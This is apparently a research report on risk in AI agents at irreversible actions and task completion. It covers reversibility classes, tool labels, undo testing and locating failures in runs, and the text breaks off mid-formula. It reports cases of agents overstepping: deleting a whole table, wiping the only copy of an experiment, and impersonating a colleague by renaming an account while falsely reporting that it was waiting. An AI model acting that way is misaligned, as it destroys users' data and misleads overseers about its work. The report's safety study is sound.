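# Risk at task completion and at irreversible actions in AI agents

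## Agents, runs and the actions that cannot be taken back

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. A tool is any software, such as a file reader, web browser, customer database or payment system, that the model can operate by writing a request in a set format. Coding assistants like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents, and so are systems that edit a company's records, move its money or change its server settings.

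When an AI system can use tools, its mistakes can become actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call a chatbot's failures informational and an agent's failures operational. If a chatbot gets a fact wrong, the reader can notice and discard the error, and nothing outside the conversation has changed, whereas an agent that makes the same error may already have deleted a record or triggered a payment.

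Much of an agent's work consists of searching, reading, comparing and drafting, which it can redo if they go badly. A few actions, such as paying, sending, deleting or deploying new software, have effects that a second try won't remove. These actions often come at the end of a task. They may be where agents go wrong, and the end of a task may be its dangerous part, but this view combines several claims, and we need to define some terms to separate them.

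### The loop

A person writes an instruction, and the model responds with a tool call, such as a request to open a file. Ordinary software, called the executor, carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model then reads everything so far (instruction, call, result) and writes the next call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call. Most current agents inherit this pattern from ReAct, a design that Yao and colleagues published in 2023.

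*PROVISO* (2026), a paper on securing agents, gives the loop a compact notation:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Each $o$ is an observation, something the agent reads, and each $a$ is an action. The history up to step $t$ is $h_t$. The model, $\pi$, draws its next action from a probability distribution over the possible ones, so two attempts from the same starting point can go differently. The history is the model's only input, so its only information about the world is what its tools have returned, which can be stale or incomplete. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mention browser agents that rely on an out-of-date view of a page, and systems that show no clear sign of whether an action worked.

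A *step* is one turn of this loop, an action together with its result. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the agent's last step. Many papers call a run a trajectory.

In the example used throughout, a company receives an invoice from a supplier and tells an agent to check it against the company's orders and deliveries, and to pay it if everything matches. The agent spends 49 steps checking. It opens the invoice, looks up the purchase order, finds the delivery notes, compares quantities and prices line by line, and compares the bank details with those on file. It pays the invoice at step 50.

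### What the agent holds and what it has changed

During those 50 steps the agent builds up a context, which is the text it has read and written so far, and it also changes things outside itself. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls the context the epistemic state and what the agent has changed outside itself the world state. The paper separates them because software can always cut the context back to an earlier step but can restore the world only in part, depending on what the agent did there.

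Suppose the accounts department checks the agent's work after step 49 and finds that it read the wrong delivery note at step 12. The agent has only read things, so nothing in the outside world needs repair. The department can cut the context back to step 11 and let the agent continue from there. It loses some computing time and perhaps an afternoon, which Zhai and colleagues leave out of the agent's state because nobody can recover them.

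Cutting the context back to step 11 has a different effect after step 50, because it removes the agent's record of the payment without reversing the payment. The agent may then repeat its checks and pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, lists this kind of duplicate among the known failures of systems that restart and replay their earlier actions.

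Zhai and colleagues derive from the two layers the principle that an agent's room to change course is limited by how reversible its past actions are. Their proof is only a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from their definition of reversibility, so it is not a discovery about how agents behave. The principle still matters in practice, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but cannot recall a delivered email any more than a weaker one can. Changing that requires changing the tools or the order of the work.

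### Commit points and task completion

A *commit point* is a step whose effect on the world the agent cannot fully undo with the authority and tools it has. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, explains that researchers on automated planning have long called an action reversible if some sequence of actions restores the earlier state. The definition here considers only what the agent itself can do, because whoever is responsible for an agent needs to know whether it can undo its own actions. A bank may be able to recall a transfer made an hour ago, but if the agent's only banking tool sends money, the payment is a commit point for that agent. According to *Always-On Agents*, payments, messages and deletions often have no literal undo because the agent does not own the systems they affect.

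The word "fully" matters too. A supplier can refund a payment, and a second email can correct the first. Each is a *compensation*, an action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state: the supplier has had the use of the money, and the recipient has read the wrong email. A step that permits only compensation is therefore still a commit point, though a milder one than a step that permits nothing. (Zhai and colleagues grade actions in four classes along these lines.)

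A commit point in this report is different from the "commitment point" in *PROVISO*, which is the moment after the model has proposed an action and before the executor runs it. Every action has such a moment, including opening a file. A commit point is a particular kind of step, and a run may contain several or none.

By definition, a commit point can occur at any step of a run. For example, at step 20 the invoice agent might find two delivery notes with the same number, assume one is a duplicate and delete it to keep the folder tidy. If the company has no backup, that deletion is a commit point with thirty steps still to go. If the remaining checks needed the deleted note as evidence, the agent has damaged its own later work as well as the company's records. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an early irreversible action limits later corrections, so its harm includes everything that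 follows from it. They also cite a case from a catalogue of agent failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and it deletes the whole database table.

The last step need not be a commit point. If the company had asked only for a draft report on whether to pay, step 50 would write a file that anyone could correct or discard. The report could still leave out a discrepancy or list a check that the agent never made. *Task completion* is the last part of a run, in which the agent assembles its result, checks it, hands it over and reports that it is done.

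A commit point is a kind of step, and task completion is a stretch of the run. In the invoice example they coincide at step 50. This is fairly common in office work, and it makes such runs poor evidence by themselves. Someone who studied a thousand paid invoices and found trouble at step 50 could not tell whether it arose because the step was last or because it was a payment. To separate the two, they would need runs with a deletion in the middle and runs that end with only a draft.

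### Three claims that sound like one

This report examines the claim that agents' failures cluster at irreversible actions and at the end of a task. People who say this may mean any of three things.

They may mean that agents make mistakes more often near the end of a run. On this *frequency* reading, the agent is more likely to misread a figure at step 48 than at step 8, perhaps because the long history makes the instruction harder to follow or because the final steps are harder.

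They may mean that agents make mistakes throughout the run and that the mistakes take effect at the end (the *delay* reading). Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how this would happen. An agent makes an unverified assumption at step 2, the following steps build on it, and by the end the agent is relying on a series of inferences it has never checked. Say the company has two suppliers with nearly the same name, and at step 2 the agent opens the wrong supplier's file. The bank details it later compares are then the wrong supplier's too. At step 50 it pays a firm that sent no invoice, although the payment is well-formed and is the right next action given what is in the agent's context.

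Or they may mean that the worst harm comes from a few irreversible actions, however rarely those go wrong and wherever they fall. This is the *severity* reading. Harm that someone can undo does tend to be small, but there are exceptions in both directions. A change to a server's settings may be perfectly reversible and still keep customers out for an hour before anyone reverses it, while plenty of irreversible actions, such as a routine email to a colleague, do no damage even when they contain an error. The severity reading is therefore not true by definition, and how much of the total harm passes through commit points is an empirical question.

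A simple calculation shows how easy it is to confuse the frequency and delay readings. Suppose the invoice agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at every step, and any mistake nobody catches leads to a wrong payment. The chance that all 50 steps go well is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60.5 per cent, so roughly 39.5 per cent of payments are wrong. An auditor who looks only at outcomes will record every one of these failures at step 50, because that is when the agent sends the money. Yet in more than 98 of every 100 wrong payments, the first mistake came earlier. The final step is exactly as reliable as the others, but it appears responsible for every failure in the record of outcomes. Real agents don't have constant and independent error rates, and they do catch some of their own mistakes, but the distortion does not depend on these particular numbers.

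Each reading therefore needs its own evidence. To support the frequency reading, researchers have to know how many runs reached each step and in how many of them the agent went wrong there, not just how many failures came late. For the delay reading, they have to work backwards through failed runs to find the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had then. For the severity reading, they need a measure of the damage and a count of the irreversible actions that did no harm, which incident reports by their nature leave out.

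The safeguards a builder needs depend on which explanation is right. If agents get worse late in a run, it makes sense to shorten runs or give the last stretch to a fresh agent with a clean context. If early mistakes are surfacing late, neither remedy helps much. Reviewing only the payment request doesn't help much either, because the request is in order and the mistake was made 48 steps earlier. The reviewer has to check the facts behind the payment. If the problem is the severity of errors, irreversible actions need protection wherever they occur in the run, even if the agent's error rate is low and constant. All three explanations may hold at once, in different proportions for different kinds of work.

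### Longer tasks and less supervision

The problem has become more pressing because agents now take on much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that the length the leading models can manage keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

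These lengths measure how long the tasks take humans, not agents, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The trend also concerns tasks with answers that a computer or an examiner can check, which much ordinary work lacks. Agents still fail half of their attempts at tasks of the reported length. Figures from daily use are lower. OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46 per cent of delegated research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Even so, a task of several hours has more steps than a task of a few minutes at which an agent can pick up a wrong fact or reach a commit point that nobody foresaw.

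People do not necessarily watch those steps. Zhai and colleagues write that once a user submits a request, current agents return control only when they finish or fail. This describes the default well enough, though some of the systems they discuss let an agent pause for approval.

Companies seem undecided about letting agents change live systems without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56 per cent of respondents said that they already let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. The fall may owe as much to who answered as to any change in opinion, but both figures are above half.

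It is also hard for a person who checks on the run to see what went wrong. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that when an agent fills a gap with a guess, it typically does so without saying so and leaves no record of the missing information. An accounts manager who opened the invoice run at step 50 would find a payment request and 49 orderly steps before it, but nothing to show that the agent mistook one supplier for another at step 2.

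## Deciding which actions are commit points

The builder of the invoice agent knows which tools it will have, though not which steps it will take, and can decide for each tool whether a call could be a commit point. Two papers published in 2026 offer classes of action that can be used to make this decision. Their classifications match for most kinds of action but differ for email, which is one of the first tools an office agent is likely to get.

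### Two sets of classes

Zhai and colleagues define four classes by what an action does to the world outside the agent. An *idempotent* action, such as reading a file or querying a database, does not modify that world at all. A *reversible* action $a$ has an inverse $a^{-1}$ that exactly cancels it:

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}$$

Here exec is the change an action makes, the circle means that the change on the right happens first, and id means no change. One of the paper's examples is creating a file, since deleting the file undoes it. A *compensable* action can't be fully undone, but compensation, such as correcting a wrong email or cancelling a ticket for a fee, leaves the world in an acceptable state. For an *irreversible* action, no compensation exists or it costs too much. The paper's examples are a settled financial transaction and deleting unique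 data without a backup.

The name of the first class is misleading. In computing, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is what the paper's formula for the class expresses. Deleting a file fits the formula because a second deletion does nothing, but the first deletion still changes the world. A builder should therefore classify actions by the description (no change to the world) rather than the name. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, treat safe repetition and invertibility as separate properties, and argue that these and other properties cannot be placed on a single scale from reversible to irreversible.

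*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes. The table lists them beside the other four, with examples from the invoice agent's work.

| Class | What recovery takes | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing: the call changes no outside state, within a boundary that someone has declared | Idempotent | Opening the invoice |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and nobody outside has observed the change | Reversible | Editing a private working file after saving a copy |
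| R2, compensable | A follow-up step, identified beforehand and with a predictable limit on its cost, whose result counts as equivalent to the old state | Compensable | Booking a courier whom the company can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost | Paying a supplier who would have to agree to a refund |
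| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another consequence beyond recall or compensation | Usually irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a delivery note |

Under this report's definition, any R2, R3 or R4 call is a commit point, and so is any compensable or irreversible action in the four-class scheme. The extra class in the R scheme is useful because it separates damage that somebody else can repair (R3) from damage that nobody can (R4).

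The two papers disagree about email because they have different purposes. Zhai and colleagues ask whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes the instructions halfway through, and a correction may be enough for that. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the agent should act alone. They put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, because a correction does not remove what the recipient has learned. Their answer is safer for a builder worried about damage.

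A tool's class can also change as the situation changes. *POLAR* has a tier for "bounded reversibility", in which an undo counts only while a stated condition on the current state holds. An order that the company can cancel only until the warehouse ships it would fit this tier, because cancelling is an exact undo until then. The builder therefore has to record the condition along with the class.

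### What a real undo requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The agent must already have authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first condition. It might show a supplier's old bank details after the agent changes them, but the agent may not have permission to change them back, and another department may already have paid the new account. The second condition fails if the agent can remove a colleague from a shared folder but only an administrator can restore access. If the agent emails the wrong price list to a customer, the company still has the right list and the authority to send it, but the email is a commit point because failing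 the third condition alone is enough.

The builder can sometimes make an action reversible, so that it is no longer a commit point. For example, deleting a duplicate delivery note at step 20 stops being a commit point if the company saves a copy of each note and gives the agent a tool to restore it. Waghmare and Sufi allow a call to be put in a lower class this way only if the system confirms before each call that it has made the copy. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

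### Sorting the tools

The procedure below combines these conditions with the rules in Waghmare and Sufi's classifier, a program that assigns a class to each proposed call.

1. List every tool the agent can call, including general ones such as a command line or a browser. A general tool starts in the class of the worst thing it can do.
2. For each tool, write down everything that a successful call changes, including what it sets off in other systems.
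3. Check each of those effects against the three conditions. If any condition fails, ask who could repair the effect and at what cost. The worst effect decides the tool's class.
4. Lower the class for particular inputs only if they have a narrow form that is known to be safe, such as a preview option that writes nothing. The absence of an obviously dangerous word is not enough.
5. Put anything unrecognised in R4.
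6. Record the reason for each class, along with the copy, permission or time limit on which it depends.

The sixth step makes it possible to check the classes. For example, someone can test the claim "The agent can restore this file from last night's backup", and the claim will become false if the company changes its backups.

### Hard cases

If an agent publishes a post and deletes it a minute later, the website is restored, but people may have read the post, so publishing it belongs in R4. Trofimov and Novikov call the general problem phantom compensation. In their example, an agent withdraws an offer to a supplier who has already acted on it, and the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did. An edit to an internal document is harder to classify when it automatically notifies several people. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an edit by whether the agent can restore the document and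 treat the notification as incidental, but they admit that a reviewer who counts every notification will choose a higher class.

A refundable payment belongs in R2 only if the agent can obtain the refund itself and knows what it will cost. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and the total is over budget, so the agent cancels them. The hotel booking is reversed, but the flight ticket is non-refundable and the money is lost. The same booking tool might also sell refundable tickets, so the action's class has to depend on the fare as well as the tool.

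A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, looks like R0, but it can call a function that writes to the database. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not accept the first word as proof. An AI assistant that helped with their study recommended R0 for a browser search tool, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. Reading can also disclose information. An agent that has just read a supplier's bank details could include them in the address of a web page it requests, which would send them to whoever runs that website.

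Rolling back a software deployment restores the old version of the program but does not undo what the new version did in the meantime. If the new version charged some customers twice before anyone noticed, the rollback does not refund them, so the third condition has failed. Waghmare and Sufi also put changes to availability in R3, however quickly someone can reverse them. By that rule, a change to a server's settings that keeps customers out for an hour is a commit point too. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on which effects the builder counts. For a deployment, these should include the effects of a faulty version, since faults are the reason for having a rollback.

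### Severity and permission

A reversible action can do more harm than an irreversible one. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates the tools in a simulated office workspace for reversibility and, separately, for how severe an attack through them could be. Creating a calendar event is reversible but can reach severity level 4, depending on whether the participants include an outsider, while deleting a local file is irreversible but stays at level 3. A builder who protected only the irreversible tools would leave the calendar tool unprotected.

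Whether an action is permitted is a separate question from whether it can be undone. The invoice agent has the company's authority to pay matching invoices, but this does not make the payments easier to recover. An agent might also make a reversible edit to a file it was not allowed to open. *POLAR*, which gives each action a numerical score for reversibility, notes that the score measures neither overall safety nor whether the user authorised the action. The builder needs to know how much harm an action could do, whether it is allowed, and whether it can be undone. The builder also needs to know whether the agent is allowed to undo it, since that may require authority that the original action did not.

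### The registry and the hints

Waghmare and Sufi assigned the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools written by other people. They put 333 tools (62.1 per cent) in R0, 31 (5.8 per cent) in R1, 18 (3.4 per cent) in R2, 39 (7.3 per cent) in R3 and 115 (21.5 per cent) in R4. About a third of the tools can therefore produce a commit point, and most of the others only read.

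The authors drafted these labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (50.7 per cent) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. For 139 of them, Sufi approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. The review was therefore neither blind nor independent, and it cannot show how accurate the registry is. A mismatch also does not show which of the two labels is wrong.

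The overall figure gives extra weight to R1 and R2, because the sample included every tool in these classes, which are rare in the registry and produced many of the mismatches. If each class were weighted by its share of the registry, the match would be about 74 per cent. But of the 31 tools that the registry labels R1 (restorable), Sufi agreed on one and rated the other 30 higher. The paper's suggested policy lets an agent use R1 tools first and tell someone afterwards, so this is the label that a builder should trust least without a test.

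Labels seem to be more consistent when the question is coarser. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models with access to the code agreed on 89 per cent of 366 tools (a kappa of 0.70, which corrects for chance agreement). The consensus of two human annotators matched the models' label for 51 of the 56 tools the annotators were sure about. For the other five, the models had called the tool destructive, but the annotators thought its action was reversible or harmless. It makes sense to settle this yes-or-no question first and use finer classes only for the tools that need them.

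MCP has simpler labels, four hints that a server can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project also warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only when the tool deletes files, so an application should not rely on hints from a server it has no reason to trust.

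Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes and could compare the result with the registry for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 of them (24.5 per cent), with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Some of these differences were unavoidable because no combination of hints means "compensable", so the classes differed for all 13 comparable R2 tools. More worryingly, ten tools that the registry puts in R4 carry a read-only hint, although the registry could be wrong.

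*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8 per cent of 2,766 tools on servers drawn at random from the official MCP registry. On every server, either all of the tools had hints or none did. Trofimov and Novikov found the hints in wide use in their census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, but the hints cannot fully express whether a tool has a compensating action or can hold back an effect. In 39 of the 41 open-source applications and toolkits that Yao, Yang and colleagues examined, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing by default. A builder can use the hints to draw up a first list, but they are not a sound basis for classifying an action.

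### Testing an undo before relying on it

Waghmare and Sufi also ran some of the undo procedures, and their results are a good reason to do the same. They began with an agent's edit to a file. If nobody had changed the file since, restoring the saved copy worked every time. If a colleague had since changed another paragraph, restoring the copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

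The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted both. The database then matched its earlier state exactly, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have passed. With one type of table, the undo also left behind a new internal table.

Git, which most programmers use to record versions of their code, showed a different weakness. The registry labels a commit (a saved version) as R1 because a command called a soft reset undoes it. This worked for ordinary commits. When the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the reset restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. After a colleague had added a commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

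No single class fits every case of closing a browser tab, because the result depends on the browser and the page. When the experimenters reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain web form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three browsers. Text that the page had saved locally after every keystroke always came back.

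The experiments were small and deliberately chosen, and they tested only edits made one after another. They can show that a claimed undo fails under some condition, but not how often undos fail in practice. That is enough for a builder, who can copy the method by performing the action on test data, having a second person change something, running the undo, and checking that the mistake is gone and the later work has survived. The user should also see the result. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, the rollback window shows which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically.

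### How often agents take irreversible actions

Counting an agent's tools is a poor way to estimate how often it uses each one. Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and use it to infer the minimum number of actions in a run that are neither. The inference works only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If the invoice agent has five tools and only one makes payments, the ratio is 0.8 and the formula predicts at least ten such actions in 50 steps, but the agent makes only one payment.

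Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of actual use. It examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified each call from its context, including the earlier conversation. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, though they validated the classifications on internal data where they could. Claude could not tell real actions from tests, and some of the riskiest calls were probably security evaluations. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times in one task, and this lowers the irreversible share.

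The 0.8 per cent figure also depends on which actions count as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Waghmare and Sufi would put in R4 and Zhai and colleagues would call compensable. The figure may exclude purchases that the agent could cancel for a fee, although they are commit points. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded benchmark runs through a gate that stops every call in R2 or above, and it would have stopped about 22 per cent of calls in the ordinary runs. Those runs were mostly customer-service tasks, in which the agent's job is to change a booking or an order.

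Two other figures do not measure the share of all actions that are irreversible. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from downloads that tools which modify something outside the agent rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. That estimate includes every file-editing tool, and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 40 per cent of reported harms to files with a known outcome were unrecoverable, but this covers only cases in which something had already gone wrong.

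Even if only 0.8 per cent of calls are irreversible ones, they could occur in a large share of runs. If they were spread evenly and independently, about a third of 50-step runs would contain at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would make the true share smaller, but Anthropic could not measure it because it could not link separate calls into runs.

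## Finding where in a run a failure starts, shows and becomes final

A builder can use a list of commit points to see which steps can do lasting damage, but not to find where the mistakes behind that damage began. If the invoice agent pays the wrong firm at step 50, it may have made the mistake at that step or opened the wrong file at step 2. Telling these cases apart requires examining failed runs, which several research groups did in 2026. Their answers range from the first fifth of a run to past the middle, partly because they were looking for different things.

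### Four positions in a failed run

The *first mistake* is the earliest step that an annotator judges wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The *symptom* is the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message or a failed test. The *point of no return* is the step after which the agent has almost no chance of completing the task. The fourth position is the step that does the harm, if there is one.

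The table shows these positions in the invoice run, in which the agent confuses two suppliers, and in a real run from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the real run, a coding agent had to build a website inside a folder managed by Git, but its command to enter the folder failed without any message.

| Position | Wrong firm paid | Website built in the wrong folder |
|---|---|---|
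| First mistake | Step 2: the agent opens the file of a supplier with a similar name | Step 2: the agent takes the lack of a message for success |
| Point of no return | Step 30: the agent finishes with the supplier's file and never opens it again | Step 6: the agent starts work and never checks where it is |
| Harm | Step 50: the payment | None that lasts, since someone can move the files |
| Symptom | Weeks after the run, when the real supplier asks for its money | Step 23: Git reports that the folder is not one it manages |

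A point of no return is different from a commit point. At step 30 of the invoice run, the agent has lost its own chance of noticing the wrong file, but nothing outside the agent has changed, and a clerk who noticed the mistake could fix it in a minute. A task can also still be achievable after a commit point. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space, cleared the largest folder it could find and finished its task. The run counted as solved on the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), but the folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

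Harm can also occur long before the end of a run that achieves nothing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It made both of its external changes, the new account name and the misdirected message, before it began waiting.

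### Labelling steps by reading the run

Researchers usually find where a failure starts, shows and becomes final by reading the record of a run and marking the wrong steps. Rahman and colleagues did this on the largest scale, with 2,518 runs: 1,851 tasks in a computer terminal, 565 repairs to real software and 102 analyses of biological data. They counted a step as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77) and on which step it was (0.73). The terminal and software runs also had a label for every step, which the researchers checked against earlier datasets.

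In the labelled runs, mistakes came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time in the software runs and 5.3 per cent in the terminal runs. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4 and 58.1 per cent. Some of this gap would appear even if no mistake ever caused another, because wrong steps are concentrated in hard tasks. But many mistakes do seem to be caused by earlier ones. A language model read each run with its labels and judged whether each mistake was new or caused by an earlier one. It judged 58 per cent of mistakes to be new in the first third of a run, 46 per cent in the middle third and 39 per cent in the last third.

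That decline in the share of fresh faults is weaker evidence against the frequency reading than it looks, because the total number of mistakes rises from the first third to the last. If the last third contains one and a half times as many mistakes as the first, it contains about the same number of fresh ones. The finding shows that much of the trouble late in a run comes from earlier mistakes, but not that agents make fewer new mistakes late in a run. Settling that would require estimating the hazard, the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch given that it has not failed so far.

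About 84 per cent of the failed terminal and software runs ended on a step that looked correct. This fits the idea that failures come some time after the mistakes that cause them, but it also follows partly from how mistakes are defined. An agent that hands over bad work is counted as acting correctly if it had no reason to doubt the work.

The first mistake comes earlier in some kinds of work than in others. Among the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues published as a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 in terminal tasks and step 14 in software repairs, although the median run was about equally long in both (24 and 23 steps). In 588 other runs, about 43 per cent of all failures, the annotators found no single first mistake. Those runs failed through a series of weak decisions, so there may be no single point where they went wrong.

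A first mistake also doesn't determine whether a run fails. Agents still solved about three quarters of the software tasks in which they had made a mistake, but fewer than a fifth of the terminal tasks in which they had. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because software has tests that fail when the code is wrong and the terminal tasks provided less feedback of this kind. If they are right, the invoice agent is less likely to recover from opening the wrong supplier's file, because no test fails when it does so.

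Zhao and colleagues labelled the decisive error, the point of no return and the first symptom in 1,184 failed terminal runs. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised every one. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return at step 12 and the median first symptom at step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was only one step, even though the medians for those two points are five steps apart. In 39 per cent of runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

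Their decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the failure, so it can come later than the first mistake. In 71 per cent of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. The researchers also placed the point of no return by reading the runs. They saw no recovery after that point, but they acknowledge that this does not prove recovery was impossible. This study and the one by Rahman and colleagues both use terminal runs by several of the same models from 2025, so their matching findings on step 7 are not independent. Newer agents may recover more often than these models did.

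Wang and colleagues traced failures to even earlier points in the run. They studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, and recorded the earliest fault in each run that contributed to the final failure. In the 88 runs from their main collection, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the wrong answer followed after a median of another 67% of the run's length.

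Anthropic's Claude, a language model, made all of these annotations, and the researchers report no agreement figures from human annotators. This is a serious reservation because when Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake, even the best matched the human label in fewer than a third of the long runs. The only outside comparison is with human labels already attached to the 88 runs, which mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The origin Claude marked matched that step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. An earlier origin does not necessarily contradict the human label, since a wrong assumption can enter a plan some steps before the agent acts on it.

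In 68 of the study's 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on this evidence in only seven. Wang and colleagues also found a kind of late failure that no agent had caused. In one part of the collection, a content filter at the model provider cut off 26 of 58 runs, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Counting those answers as agents' mistakes would exaggerate the danger of the last step. The sample is no use for studying irreversible actions, because in 92 of the 95 runs the agents never touched a shared or outside system.

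*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that failures can start well into a run. Three annotators labelled each of 486 failed runs, 400 in simulated customer service and 86 in software repair. They looked for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure and often found it in the middle or later part of the run. Qi and colleagues' explanation is that the agent first gathers information from the customer or the code and only then makes the decisions that matter. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, they found 331 errors that were not responsible for the failure, 61.9 per cent of which the agent later repaired.

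The invoice agent reads for most of the run and acts at the end, which makes it more like the customer-service agents than like a coding agent in a terminal. Its failures may therefore not start in the first quarter of the run, even though those of terminal agents do.

### Restarting the agent from the middle

A reader can judge whether a step was sensible, but finding out what the agent would have done next takes an experiment. The researcher restores the state after a given step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and counts how often it succeeds. If the agent often succeeds when restarted after step 11 but never after step 12, it lost the task at step 12. This works only in a test environment, where the researcher can undo everything, including payments.

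Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, make the idea precise. A *prefix* is the part of a run up to some step, and its value is the agent's chance of success from there:

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[Y = 1 \mid h_t, \pi, B - t]$$

In this formula $h_t$ is the history after step $t$, $\pi$ is the agent, $Y = 1$ means that it completes the task, and $B$ is the number of steps it may take in total. Every failed run starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero. The drop at each step is the value just before it minus the value just after it, and the *decisive step* $t^*$ is the one with the largest drop:

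$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t), \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t \Delta_t$$

Suppose the invoice agent normally pays correctly 90 per cent of the time. After it opens the wrong file at step 2, restarts succeed 40 per cent of the time, because the agent sometimes notices the address on the invoice. After step 30, they succeed 5 per cent of the time. If the fall between steps 3 and 30 is gradual, step 2 is decisive, with a drop of 50 percentage points.

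The point of no return needs more caution, because a researcher who sees no successes in a few restarts may just have been unlucky. Shen and colleagues therefore use $\overline{U}(h_s)$, an upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the value after step $s$, and take the earliest step from which this bound stays at or below 0.15:

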